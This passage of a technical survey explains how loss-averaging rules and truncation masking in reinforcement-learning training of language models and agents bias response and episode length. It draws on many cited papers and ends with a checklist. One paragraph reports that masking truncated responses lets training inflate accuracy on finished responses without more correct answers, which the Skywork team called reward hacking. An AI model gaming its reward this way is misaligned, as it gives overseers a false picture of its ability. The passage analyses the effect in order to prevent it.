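|---|---|---|---|
| Score as 0 and keep in the loss | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Drop from the loss, count as 0 in the baseline | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Drop from both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of all three treatments on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Scoring truncated responses as zero reduced the truncation rate most. Dropping them from both places made the rate climb, and overall training accuracy fell even though accuracy on finished responses rose. The remaining treatment's results fell between these two.

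The report shows that when truncated responses score zero, the expected reward is the probability of finishing times the accuracy of finished responses, so training can improve either one. Masking truncated responses, which drops them from both the loss and the baseline, removes the incentive to finish. Suppose that in ten attempts a model gets four right and four wrong, and two hit the limit. If the four wrong attempts also ran over, accuracy on finished responses would rise from 50% to 100% with no more correct answers. The Skywork team considered this a form of reward hacking and used no mask in its final recipe. All three models were equally accurate when allowed 32,000 tokens, but the one trained without a mask used fewer tokens.

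Other experiments also found that masking lengthens responses. In *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training tricks, models with a 20,000-token limit wrote longer responses when the code filtered out truncated ones. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), on coding models, found that masking more of the truncated responses made response length grow faster and settle closer to the limit. Masking only some of them, chosen by criteria such as the absence of repetition, made training more stable than masking all or none. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports better results without filtering in its last stage of mathematics training, which had a 32,000-token limit.

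When a length limit reflects a stated preference for brevity, the shortening it causes isn't leakage. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, gave zero reward to any response over 4,000 tokens because they wanted concise models. Average length fell by 77% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 69% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Accuracy rose on all five mathematics benchmarks, though the larger model gained only 0.2 points on one of them.

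Liu, Dong and colleagues subtract each prompt's own mean reward and then rescale over the whole batch. A prompt whose responses all earn the same reward therefore keeps a weight of zero, as long as every response counts equally in the batch statistics. Rescaling within each prompt's group of responses gave lower accuracy at similar lengths. A likely reason is that GRPO's formula gives a lone success among 16 responses a weight of √15, or about 3.9, and with a tight length limit that success is often the response that happened to be short. Early in training, all 16 responses earned zero on about half the prompts. Those prompts provided no training signal, so the researchers replaced them with prompts that had mixed results.

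Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, use a hybrid for JetBrains' coding model, with a leave-one-out baseline and a pooled average. In a penalty zone just below the length limit, a response's reward falls from its normal score to a set floor, and they drop responses over the limit from the loss. If the floor is below the baseline, this creates an odd incentive, because a response that finishes just within the limit has a negative weight, while one that runs slightly over has none. The penalty zone should keep most responses away from the limit, but Kojic and colleagues don't test the rule separately. They also don't specify whether dropped responses still count in the baseline, which can decide whether the rule leaks, as the table shows.

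### Episodes that finish first

Asynchronous systems can select episodes by length without any explicit filter. Suppose 64 workers start together, each choosing an episode length of 2 or 8 steps with equal probability, and the trainer takes the first 32 episodes to finish. Nearly all of them will be short. With a reward of 1 and no baseline, each short episode pushes the policy towards short episodes by 0.5. A constant divisor doesn't help, because the long episodes that would cancel this push are missing.

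The skew should fade if workers begin a new episode as soon as they finish the previous one. Long episodes arrive late, but over time the trainer receives long and short episodes in the proportions the policy produces. The skew becomes permanent if the trainer abandons unfinished episodes whenever it has enough data.

Developers of several large models describe the startup problem. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), shorter sequences tend to finish first and dominate the initial batches, so the system can discard early short samples until the mix of lengths settles. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that taking episodes in order of arrival could create a spurious link between length and reward. Its system generates several batches' worth of episodes before the first update, sorts them by length and draws each training batch from across the range. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical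 Report* (2026) modifies an earlier method that stops generating once it has enough responses and resumes the unfinished ones later. The modified version moves the responses for a given batch of data into training together. These accounts make the skew credible, but it would take a controlled comparison of collection methods to show how much it changes a model's behaviour.

Filters for stale data can have the same effect. Some systems reject a whole response if the product of its token probability ratios is too far from 1, or if any single token's ratio is. Hu and colleagues point out that both measures grow with length, so long responses are more likely to be rejected. They use the average change per token instead, which has the same scale at every length.

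### A checklist

- Print the weights for one prompt that the model always solves and one that it never solves. Both sets should be zero. If they aren't, use a group or leave-one-out baseline, or a constant divisor.
- With one response per prompt, plot length separately for easy and hard prompts, since opposite trends can hide in the average. Agents with many turns also need a baseline that matches the averaging rule.
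- Train a critic until it can tell prompts apart before letting the policy change.
- Before dividing by a group's standard deviation, look for small reward terms that vary with length. Dividing by a batch-wide figure after subtracting the group mean is safer.
- When training only on successes or only on failures, don't divide by length.
- Decide whether the token limit is part of the task. If it is, score overruns as zero and count them in the baseline. If it isn't, leave them out of both the loss and the baseline, track the truncation rate, and raise the limit if the rate climbs.
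- Compare the lengths of all the episodes the system starts with the lengths of those that reach the loss. A gap between the two reveals selection by any filter or queue, including ones nobody meant to be selective.

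## Choosing how to average the loss over single responses

A group baseline gives every response zero weight when all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, so the averaging rule matters only for prompts with mixed results. For those prompts, the rule determines how much each right or wrong answer counts, so the main danger is distortion. Leakage returns only if the positive and negative weights no longer balance.

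### Three formulas

Let Sᵢ be the sum of ∇log π over the tokens of response i, Lᵢ its length and Aᵢ its GRPO advantage. Leaving out clipping, the three common updates for a group of G responses are

GRPO, per-episode average: (1/G) Σᵢ (Aᵢ/Lᵢ) Sᵢ

DAPO, pooled average: (1/Σⱼ Lⱼ) Σᵢ Aᵢ Sᵢ

Dr. GRPO, constant divisor: (1/(G·D)) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − mean reward) Sᵢ

*DAPO* (2025) describes a modified GRPO that also changes the clipping and skips prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, by Liu and colleagues. It also stops dividing by the group's standard deviation. D is any fixed number, such as the token limit. *ARLArena* calls the three rules seq-mean-token-mean, token-mean and seq-mean-token-sum-norm.

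Suppose a group has one right answer of 200 tokens and one wrong answer of 800, and D is 1,000. The table gives the weight on each token, in thousandths, and the total over each response.

| Rule | Token of right answer | Token of wrong answer | Right answer in total | Wrong answer in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode average | 2.5 | −0.625 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pooled average | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
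| Constant divisor | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | −0.2 |

The per-episode average gives the two responses equal weight, so each token of the wrong answer counts a quarter as much as a token of the right one. The other two rules weight all tokens equally, which gives the wrong answer four times as much total weight. Much of the disagreement about averaging arises because some writers mean equal weight per response and others mean equal weight per token.

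DAPO's formula pools the tokens of one prompt's responses, so it divides each prompt's update by the total length of those responses. Prompts that need long responses therefore count for less. Pooling tokens over the whole batch avoids this.

### Short right answers and long wrong ones

Liu and colleagues argue that dividing the loss by response length pushes the policy toward shorter right answers and longer wrong ones. This happens because a short right answer gets more reinforcement per token than a long one, and a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one.

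To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model without instruction tuning, on MATH questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward gains had slowed, but Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong responses were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. This shows that the method can produce a strong model, but the result alone doesn't compare the two rules.

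The experiment removed both the length divisor and the standard deviation divisor. The standard deviation is the same for every response to a prompt, so dividing by it can't favour one length over another within a group. But it gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, and responses to those prompts may have unusual lengths. A run that removed only the length divisor would have isolated its effect.

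Liu and colleagues also found the length divisor in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. PPO's published objective has no such divisor, and the code had it before GRPO appeared. They suspect it was carried over from pretraining, where programmers pack text into blocks of fixed length, so taking the mean over a block divides by a constant. In reinforcement learning, the same line of code divides by the response length, which the policy controls. Their fix replaces that length with a constant.

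### What cancels and what remains

The argument about right and wrong answers doesn't settle what happens to length overall, since the two effects pull in opposite directions. The effective-reward identity can settle it for a single prompt. Let q be the probability that the policy solves the prompt, T the response length and b the baseline. Under the per-episode average, the effective reward is (R − b)/T, and its average is

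E[(R − b)/T] = Cov(R, 1/T) + (q − b) E[1/T]

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive here if right answers tend to be shorter. Taking the gradient with b held fixed, and then setting b to q, gives

expected update = E[1/T] ∇q + ∇Cov(R, 1/T)

The term (q − b) ∇E[1/T], which would have changed length directly, has disappeared. The first remaining term is the true policy gradient with a smaller step size. The second is the distortion, which increases the covariance between a response being correct and being short.

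If correctness and length are independent, and stay independent as the policy changes, the covariance and its gradient are both zero. The per-episode average then points in exactly the right direction. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't change this, because it depends only on the rewards.

Even when episode length and success are currently independent, the per-episode average can still push the agent towards shorter or longer episodes. In the earlier choice between 2 steps and 8, suppose the agent picks each length half the time and has the same success rate, q, at both. If a single parameter sets the length, the update to that parameter is zero. But if the agent has separate length parameters for attempts that are going well and attempts that are going badly, the per-episode average pushes the first towards short episodes by q(1 − q) × 0.094 and the second towards long episodes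 by the same amount. At q = 0.5, each push is 0.023. With a constant divisor, both pushes are zero.

Average length is initially unchanged at q = 0.5 because right and wrong attempts are equally common. At q = 0.8 it falls, since most attempts are right and getting shorter, and at q = 0.2 it rises. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* describes the same pattern, with high accuracy leading to shorter responses and low accuracy to longer ones.

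Language models probably fall between these cases. A model can't determine for certain whether its answer is right, but it can often detect when it is stuck and learn to write longer responses when that happens. So Liu and colleagues' argument holds to the extent that a model can adjust the lengths of right and wrong answers separately. Average length is a poor test of the argument because it can stay flat while those two lengths diverge.

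### Why GSPO is more sensitive

The derivation above only partly supports the claim in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that the length bias matters little in GRPO. Any push shared by all responses cancels, but the gap between right and wrong ones can still grow. The paper finds a much larger effect in GSPO, which compares the new and old probabilities of a whole response:

sᵢ = (π(response i) / π_old(response i))^(1/Lᵢ)

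The exponent brings the length divisor back. Before clipping, the update is (1/G) Σᵢ sᵢ (Aᵢ/Lᵢ) Sᵢ. On fresh data every sᵢ is 1, so GSPO and GRPO make the same update. They can therefore affect length differently only when the trainer makes several updates from one batch and clipping starts to remove responses.

GSPO clips whole responses at a time. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that GSPO clips about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learns more efficiently. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) explains that a response with a positive advantage stops contributing when its ratio rises above the upper limit, and one with a negative advantage stops when its ratio falls below the lower limit.

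*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* used clipping limits of 0.998 and 1.0025 in its GSPO experiments. The lower limit is closer to 1, so if right and wrong answers move equally far, clipping removes more of the wrong ones. Suppose half the responses are right, and clipping removes 10% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones at every length. The average weight before division is then 0.5 × (0.45 − 0.40) = 0.025 instead of zero. In the 2-step/8-step example, dividing by length then produces a push of 0.0023 towards the short episode. This is a fortieth of the leak with a constant reward of 1 and no baseline, but it could accumulate over many updates.

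The paper's remedy, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division by length. An imbalance in clipping then no longer favours any length, unless clipping itself depends on length. It may, because a long response's ratio is averaged over more tokens and so tends to stay closer to 1.

Switching from GSPO to LUSPO raised the average response length on validation problems from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 6,757 to 11,014 for a 30-billion-parameter one. It also raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 11.8% to 14.7% for the smaller model and from 76.7% to 83.6% for the larger. In a vision-language model trained on one dataset, response length collapsed under GSPO but grew under GRPO with every other setting unchanged.

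These results are consistent with the clipping explanation but don't prove it, because the paper doesn't count clipped responses by sign or include a GSPO run with equal limits on both sides. The data also mattered, since GSPO's responses did not collapse when the researchers added harder mathematics problems. Stale data can shorten responses even without the per-episode divisor. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) followed DAPO's default of sampling 512 prompts and updating on 32 at a time, and both response length and validation scores fell. When they sampled and updated on the same 64 prompts, length rose throughout and scores held steady.

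LUSPO leaves the exponent inside the ratio, so length still affects the update in another way when responses come from an older policy. *ReSPO* (2026) points out that two responses can have the same GSPO weight even though the new policy has moved much further on the longer one. If the new policy raises the log-probability of each token by 0.001, GSPO gives a 1,000-token response and a 4,000-token response the same weight, 1.001. The exact correction would be 2.7 for the first and 55 for the second. Weights like 55 would make training very noisy, so GSPO's choice is defensible.

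### The case against pooling

Pooling and constant divisors avoid the preference for short right answers, but they let length change the balance between positive and negative updates. In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang and colleagues show this by splitting a group's responses by the sign of their advantage. Under pooling, the weight of the positive part is proportional to the average length of the right answers, and that of the negative part to the average length of the wrong ones. If wrong answers are twice as long, the negative part has twice the weight. Fan and colleagues make the same objection.

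Huang and colleagues call this a bias and show that the training loss under pooling drifts far above zero when wrong answers are long. The loss is misleading here because it measures whether the token weights add up to zero, not whether each response's sum Sᵢ counts in full. With large groups, pooling gives right answers an effective reward of (1 − q) divided by the average length and wrong answers −q divided by the average length, regardless of the individual response's length.

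Still, an update with the right average direction can be a bad one in practice if large negative weights make it noisy. Huang and colleagues' alternative averages the token losses separately over the k right answers and the G − k wrong ones, then combines the two:

(k/G) × (token average over right answers) + ((G − k)/G) × (token average over wrong answers)

They compared the three rules on two models and two sets of training problems, training for 500 steps with 16 sampled responses per prompt. The table shows average percentage accuracy on six benchmarks, first at its peak during training and then at the last step.

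| Model and training data | Per-episode | Pooled | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

The balanced rule has the best final accuracy in three of the four settings and the second best in the other. Pooling has lower final accuracy than the per-episode average in three of the four, even where its peak was higher. Many of the gaps are under a point, and the results include no measure of variation across seeds, so only the larger gaps deserve much confidence.

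Huang and colleagues suggest that pooling should do better when response lengths vary widely but right and wrong answers are similar in length, as with the 7-billion-parameter model. They suggest that the per-episode average should do better when lengths vary little but wrong answers are much longer, as with the smaller model. In the final scores on DAPO-17k, however, the per-episode average did better on both models.

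Nohara and colleagues independently found that training with the per-episode average was unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and that wrong answers became much longer than right ones. For this model, the standard deviation of response length within a prompt was 1.10 times the mean. A model that had already learned to write long reasoning had a ratio of 0.45 and trained stably.

### Noise as a reason to divide by length

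Another defence of dividing by length is that long responses have noisier gradients. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) sampled 128 responses to one mathematics question and measured how far each response's gradient was from the average. The squared distance grew roughly in proportion to length, as it would if each token added independent noise.

If every response carries the same signal on average, it makes sense to give the short ones more weight. For a pair of responses of 200 and 800 tokens, their formulas give pooling and the constant divisor 25% more noise relative to signal than the per-episode average. Shen and colleagues likewise describe Dr. GRPO as reducing bias but increasing variance.

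He and colleagues propose weighting response i by

(1/D) × Lᵢ^(−α) / Σⱼ Lⱼ^(−α)

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is a constant divisor. They call the rule unbiased for every α because the weights always add up to 1/D. That would be true if lengths were fixed in advance, but the policy chooses them, and a response's gradient depends on its length. In the 2-step/8-step example, take a constant reward of 1, no baseline, D = 1 and groups of two. At α = 1 the expected update is 0.15 towards the short episode, where an unbiased rule would give zero. A group baseline removes this leak, as it does for GRPO, but the distortion under mixed rewards remains.

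Their results are useful whether or not the rule is unbiased. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, keeping GRPO's advantages and changing only how the loss was averaged. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, at each run's best checkpoint.

| Rule | Countdown, 3B | Countdown, 7B | Mathematics, 3B | Mathematics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode average | 81.1 | 82.7 | 50.9 | 57.3 |
| Pooled average | 80.0 | 80.4 | 50.5 | 57.8 |
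| Constant divisor | 78.1 | 79.0 | 50.2 | 57.6 |
| VL Norm, α = 1 | 84.7 | 82.1 | 50.6 | 59.0 |
| VL Norm, α = 0.75 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 51.7 | 59.2 |

The per-episode average beats pooling and the constant divisor on Countdown, where responses often ran past the token limit. On mathematics, the three methods score within 0.7 points of one another.

The 3.6-point gap between VL Norm at α = 1 and the per-episode average on Countdown with the 3B model is odd. Both methods divide each response's loss by its length, so they weight responses within a group in the same proportions, and He and colleagues prove that their relative noise is equal. Less noise within a group therefore can't explain the gap. The remaining difference is that VL Norm doesn't shrink the whole update when responses are long, so step size, or chance, is the likelier explanation.

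The noise measurement also suggests a reason, largely unrelated to bias, why Balanced Aggregation might be steadier. By a standard result in policy-gradient theory, the constant baseline that minimizes variance is the average reward weighted by the squared size of Sᵢ. If that squared size grows in proportion to length, the best baseline is the average reward per token, not per response. Suppose half the answers are right, and right answers average 200 tokens while wrong ones average 800. The average reward is 0.5 per response but 0.2 per token. With a baseline of 0.2, a right answer has a weight of 0.8 and a wrong one −0.2, the same four-to-one ratio that Balanced Aggregation produces. The expected direction is the same as with a baseline of 0.5, but the variance is about 36% lower.

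With large groups, Balanced Aggregation amounts to pooling with a better baseline. With small groups, it can behave more like the per-episode average. If only one of the 16 answers is right, averaging over the right answers divides that response's loss by its own length. Combining a constant divisor with a per-token baseline computed from the other responses in the group would avoid this, but none of the experiments above tests that combination.

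### Longer responses as a goal

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* treats faster growth in length as a sign of greater capability. Nohara and colleagues tested that idea more directly by training families of models to different average lengths, mostly with penalties of varying strength. In many of their settings, accuracy rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. For Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, the best model with a length penalty scored 24.7% at about 6,600 tokens, while a model trained with pooling and no penalty scored 19.5% at more than 12,000 tokens.

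They found that the most common answer to a problem kept getting more accurate as responses lengthened, but individual responses differed from it more often. On AIME 2025, the hardest of their mathematics tests, two of the three models were still becoming more accurate at the longest lengths. The best length therefore depends on the task and the model, so neither longer nor shorter responses are evidence that an averaging rule is working.

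### Two opposite warnings

Sources disagree about which rule causes the length bias. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) attributes the bias to the pooled average and recommends the per-episode average when length creeps up without any gain in accuracy. Verma describes this as the bias Dr. GRPO was built to remove, but Liu and colleagues built Dr. GRPO to remove the per-episode divisor.

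The effective rewards show where the accounts part. Here b is close to q, and the groups are large.

| Rule | Right answer of length T | Wrong answer of length T |
|---|---|---|
| Per-episode average | (1 − q)/T | −q/T |
| Pooled average | (1 − q)/(average length) | −q/(average length) |
| Constant divisor | (1 − q)/D | −q/D |
| Balanced Aggregation | (1 − q)/(average length of right answers) | −q/(average length of wrong answers) |

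A response's own length changes its effective reward only in the top row. Verma describes a long wrong answer spreading its penalty over many tokens, which happens under the per-episode average. Under pooling, every token gets the full penalty. Verma is right that long responses have more total influence under pooling, but that influence doesn't reward length itself.

The recommendation can still work, as it did for Hu and colleagues, whose model's responses grew longer only under pooling. Noise or stale data can outweigh the effective reward. Someone whose model's responses are growing too long might reasonably try either rule, but should not expect the per-episode divisor to discourage long wrong answers.

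### Which rule to use

A constant divisor is the safest default for single responses, because its effective reward stays independent of length even when the baseline is wrong. Its updates grow with response length, which can be a problem if lengths increase several-fold during training. A pooled average over the full batch adjusts for this growth and distorts the effective reward very little in large batches. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) reports that DAPO adopted the pooled average to give tokens equal weight and to stop an unhealthy rise in entropy, the randomness of the model's token choices.

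Either rule is better than the per-episode average when long responses are necessary. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to choose between brief and extended reasoning, and uses pooling so that the extended mode, which handles the hardest problems, doesn't learn from weaker gradients. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a model to find every object in a crowded image. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to earn a positive advantage. Dividing by length would have added to the pressure to list fewer objects, so the project uses a constant divisor. This removes the extra weight on short lists, but if short lists do score better, the reward still favors them.

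If wrong answers are much longer than right ones and training becomes unstable, Balanced Aggregation is worth trying before the per-episode average, provided most groups contain several right and several wrong answers. The per-episode average is reasonable when a few runaway responses dominate the updates, or when responses to the same prompt have similar lengths, since it then distorts little. With GSPO, it is sensible to multiply each response's loss by its length and to log how many right and wrong answers the clipping removes.

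## Weighting episodes with many turns

For a single response, the averaging rule only sets the weight of each token. Agents that browse the web or operate a phone work over multiple turns, so their training code must also set the weight of each turn and each episode. Several research groups studied this in 2026 and recommended opposite fixes, partly because they started from different defaults.

### How one episode becomes many rows

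An agent's input grows with every turn, because each new observation (a web page, a screenshot, a tool's output) joins the history. Some systems train on the whole history as one long sequence. Others store each turn as a separate row with a shortened history. The episode still has only one result, which the code copies to every row.

*Outcome-Mass Alignment* gives an example in which a model attempted the same task twice in ALFWorld, a household-task benchmark. It succeeded once in 14 turns and 1,663 response tokens, and failed once after 50 turns and 6,446 tokens. The failed attempt accounts for 50 of the 64 rows (78.1%) and 79.5% of the tokens.

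The copies can affect training in two places. If the code averages the reward over rows to get a baseline, the pair's success rate comes out as 14/64, or 0.219, instead of 0.5. In general, the error is

row average − episode average = Cov(turns, reward) / (average number of turns)

which here is −9/32, or −0.281. If the code then averages the loss over rows or tokens, the failure also gets nearly four times the weight of the success.

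The table applies the common averaging rules to this pair. The last column gives the leak each rule would cause if every episode earned the same positive reward and the code subtracted no baseline.

| How the code averages the loss | Success's share | Failure's share | Leak favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens, constant divisor | 20.5% | 79.5% | nothing |
| Over all tokens together | 20.5% | 79.5% | shorter episodes, weakly in large batches |
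| Within each turn, then over all turns | 21.9% | 78.1% | shorter turns |
| Over each episode's tokens, then over episodes | 50% | 50% | episodes with fewer tokens |
| Within each turn, then over an episode's turns, then over episodes | 50% | 50% | shorter turns and fewer of them |

With averaging within each turn and a large batch, an agent given a constant reward c learns to write less per turn but has no direct reason to finish sooner. This effect doesn't arise with single responses. Given everything that happened before a turn, the turn's expected update follows the gradient of the average of c/ℓ, where ℓ is the turn's token count, and this expression doesn't include the number of turns still to come.

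*Turns Matter* (2026) uses the rule in the bottom row for a model that watches streaming video and repeatedly decides whether to respond or wait. A decision to wait presumably takes far fewer tokens than a reply, so it would count for very little in a token average. Averaging within each decision makes waiting and replying count equally, but it favors short outputs if the weights are positive on balance.

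A group baseline prevents all of these leaks, even if it counts some episodes 50 times, because any weighted average of equal rewards equals that reward. The disagreement below is therefore about distortion in groups with both successes and failures.

### Removing the step divisor

In *AsyncWebRL*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to complete tasks on real websites from screenshots. Their starting rule divided each episode's loss by its number of steps, which weakened the penalty on failures because failures averaged 12.5 steps and successes 5.1. They replaced the step count with a constant 10, the step limit on the easiest tasks. This raised a typical failure's total weight from 1 to 1.25 and lowered a typical success's from 1 to 0.51.

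Choosing 10 also made the comparison fair. At first, between 30% and 40% of the attempts in the training batch succeeded, which implies an average length of about 10 steps. The change therefore redistributed weight between episodes without much changing the overall size of the updates.

Success on unseen websites was essentially the same under both rules throughout training. With the step divisor, however, the agents took more steps, and their responses grew by about a third, to around 240 tokens per step. The time per gradient update fell over a run by 11% to 15% with the constant and by 3% to 5% with the step divisor.

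Responses grew because of a memory that the agent rewrites at every step. The agent is prompted to add what it has learned, so the memory gets longer with more steps. Under the step divisor, the agent added about one entry per step, often with a generic name such as "current_step". Only 7% of its episodes kept the same entry names from first step to last, compared with 65% under the constant.

The effective reward fits this result. A web agent can fail by submitting a wrong answer early or by running out of steps. With a baseline of 0.35, dividing by length gives a failure at step 5 an effective reward of −0.07 and a failure at step 20 only −0.0175. Running out of steps is therefore penalized less than submitting a wrong answer early, although both attempts fail. With the constant divisor, both failures get −0.035.

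Their supporting experiments are less convincing. They told the agent to compress its memory at every step but kept the step divisor, and the agent still edited its memory more than the untrained model did. Doubling the step limits made the memory grow further, but longer episodes could do that under any averaging rule.

The third experiment does not fit well with Bai and colleagues' conclusion that dividing by the step count is the common cause. RAFT++, a method that trains only on successes, also divided by the step count, and its memory grew too, though less. But when every weight is positive, dividing by length favours short episodes, so it should have reduced the number of steps. Something else, perhaps the memory prompt, probably contributed.

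The direct comparison between the two divisors is still good evidence about length, though each model was trained only once per rule. Bai and colleagues justify using one seed by citing earlier work on the same benchmark, where separate runs reached similar final scores. Their best model had a success rate of 45.4%, against 42.9% for the previous best open system. Since the two divisors gave the same success rate, that improvement must have come from other parts of their system.

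### Giving every episode the same weight

*Outcome-Mass Alignment* starts from code that averages rewards over rows and the loss over tokens, which lets long failures dominate the updates. It combines the two corrections from its gradient audit by counting each episode once in the reward statistics and giving every episode equal total weight in the loss. The equal weighting resembles the rule that Bai and colleagues removed, except that it divides by the number of tokens instead of steps.

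The main experiments trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO for 150 updates, using eight attempts per task. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved at the end of training.

| Benchmark and model size | Runs | Original | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 1 | 73.4 | 82.8 |
| ALFWorld, 3 billion | 1 | 74.2 | 81.2 |
| ALFWorld, 3 billion, new seeds | 2 | 70.3 | 86.3 |
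| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 1 | 65.6 | 70.3 |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion, new seeds | 2 | 47.3 | 58.2 |
| WebShop, 3 billion | 1 | 64.8 | 57.0 |
| WebShop with a modified reward, 3 billion | 1 | 64.8 | 73.4 |

In the original single-seed runs, the corrections raised success on ALFWorld by 9.4 points for the smaller model and 7.0 for the larger. Failures on ALFWorld commonly last until the 50-turn limit, while successes end sooner. WebShop, the online-shopping benchmark, limits episodes to 15 turns, and successes are sometimes as long as failures or longer. On WebShop, the corrections raised the smaller model's final success rate but lowered the larger model's by 7.8 points. Averaged over all of training, the smaller model's success rate was no higher with the corrections than without.

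The modified version of WebShop gives up to 10 points for a success and ends an episode early only if the agent succeeds. That probably makes failed episodes longer, which would fit the ALFWorld results. However, the modification changes both the reward and the rule for ending episodes, so the experiment can't show which change made the corrections useful.

Scores vary widely by chance from run to run. With the smaller model, the original method scored 65.6% on WebShop in the first run and about 47% in each of the two later runs, a bigger gap than any improvement in the table. The scores also look like multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 test tasks and a standard error of about 4 points on each score. The ALFWorld gains deserve more confidence because they appeared at both model sizes and in every run.

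Fan and colleagues support their choice of equal weights for EviRover with a formula. GRPO's advantages sum to zero over a group of N episodes. A pooled average multiplies each episode's advantage A by its token count L, so the total becomes N · Cov(L, A), which is negative if failures are longer. In the ALFWorld pair, advantages of +1 and −1 become token-weighted shares of +0.205 and −0.795.

Fan and colleagues argue that an excess of negative weight can make the policy's choices more random, because lowering one action's probability spreads that probability over the other actions. As with single responses, this excess need not change the average update, so their concern applies to individual updates and to training that doesn't meet the identity's assumptions. They did not compare the two rules in training.

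Long episodes may also contain less information per token. Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, distinguish turns that affect the result from routine ones. Once a coding agent has decided to look at the failing tests, it matters little whether it reruns them or reads a saved log. If every turn shares the episode's advantage, routine turns add nothing to the update on average but do add noise.

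They compare this with a method that estimates each turn's value perfectly and so gives routine turns zero weight. The second method's advantage in signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to 1/√ρ, where ρ is the share of turns that affect the result. Reducing ρ from 40% to 10% therefore doubles the advantage. In a small simulated task, the measured advantage followed this formula almost exactly over a fifty-fold range of ρ.

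Pernot and Retault propose estimating the value of each turn instead of reweighting episodes. But their result is still a reason to give each turn of a 50-turn attempt less weight if that attempt contains no more real decisions than a 14-turn one.

### When long episodes are successes

Long episodes can be a problem even when they succeed, as some did in the phone simulator that Wang and colleagues used. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model in the full simulator and another in a reduced version that hid features a task didn't need, such as the stopwatch during alarm tasks. When tested in the full simulator, the copy trained in the reduced version solved 56.1% of tasks and the other solved 51.6%. The whole net gain came from tasks whose training environment had not changed.

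They suspected that episode length was responsible. Their code averaged the loss over all turns, so a 12-turn episode counted four times as much as a 3-turn one. To test this, they continued training from a checkpoint three quarters of the way through the original run. They did this four times, combining each environment with either the original weighting or equal weight per episode. When they weighted episodes equally, they rescaled the weights to keep the average weight on a turn at 1.

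The table shows how many test tasks each continuation solved. The "earlier tasks" are 153 instances of task types that the model practised before the checkpoint but not after it, so they measure how much it forgot.

| Environment after the checkpoint | Weighting | Earlier tasks (of 153) | All tasks (of 465) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint itself | n/a | 81 | 224 |
| Full | per turn | 62 | 191 |
| Reduced | per turn | 80 | 234 |
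| Full | per episode | 80 | 221 |
| Reduced | per episode | 70 | 219 |

The reduced environment led the full one by 18 of the earlier tasks under per-turn weighting but trailed it by 10 under per-episode weighting, a swing of 28 tasks, or 18.3 percentage points. Starting from the same model, per-episode weighting prevented nearly all the net loss in the full environment but caused a loss in the reduced one.

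Wang and colleagues trace the loss in the full environment to successful episodes that went through unnecessary features before reaching the goal. Per-turn weighting gives these detours a large share of the positive updates. On the task types that the reduction affected, the positive advantages multiplied by episode length totaled 386 in the full environment and 320 in the reduced one. The corresponding negative totals were 416 and 501.

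The behaviour of the trained agents fits this account. The full-environment agent trained with per-turn weighting failed 24 tasks that it could solve at the checkpoint, and in 21 of them it got stuck in a loop. For example, when asked for the price of a train ticket, it opened a date selector and swiped until the episode stopped. The agent trained with equal weighting looked up the user's order and answered in three actions.

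In further runs, equalising weights only on the task types that the reduction affected raised the full environment's score from 62 to 79. Equalising only the episodes with positive advantages raised it to just 64, and equalising only those with negative advantages raised it to 66. Removing the extra weight on long successes wasn't enough, so long failures on the same tasks evidently matter too. It isn't clear from the experiments how the two interact.

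The 18.3-point result held in all three seeds. But the 384 training episodes reported for each continuation is the number a single run would produce, so the seeds seem to capture variation in testing more than in training.

### Why opposite remedies can both work

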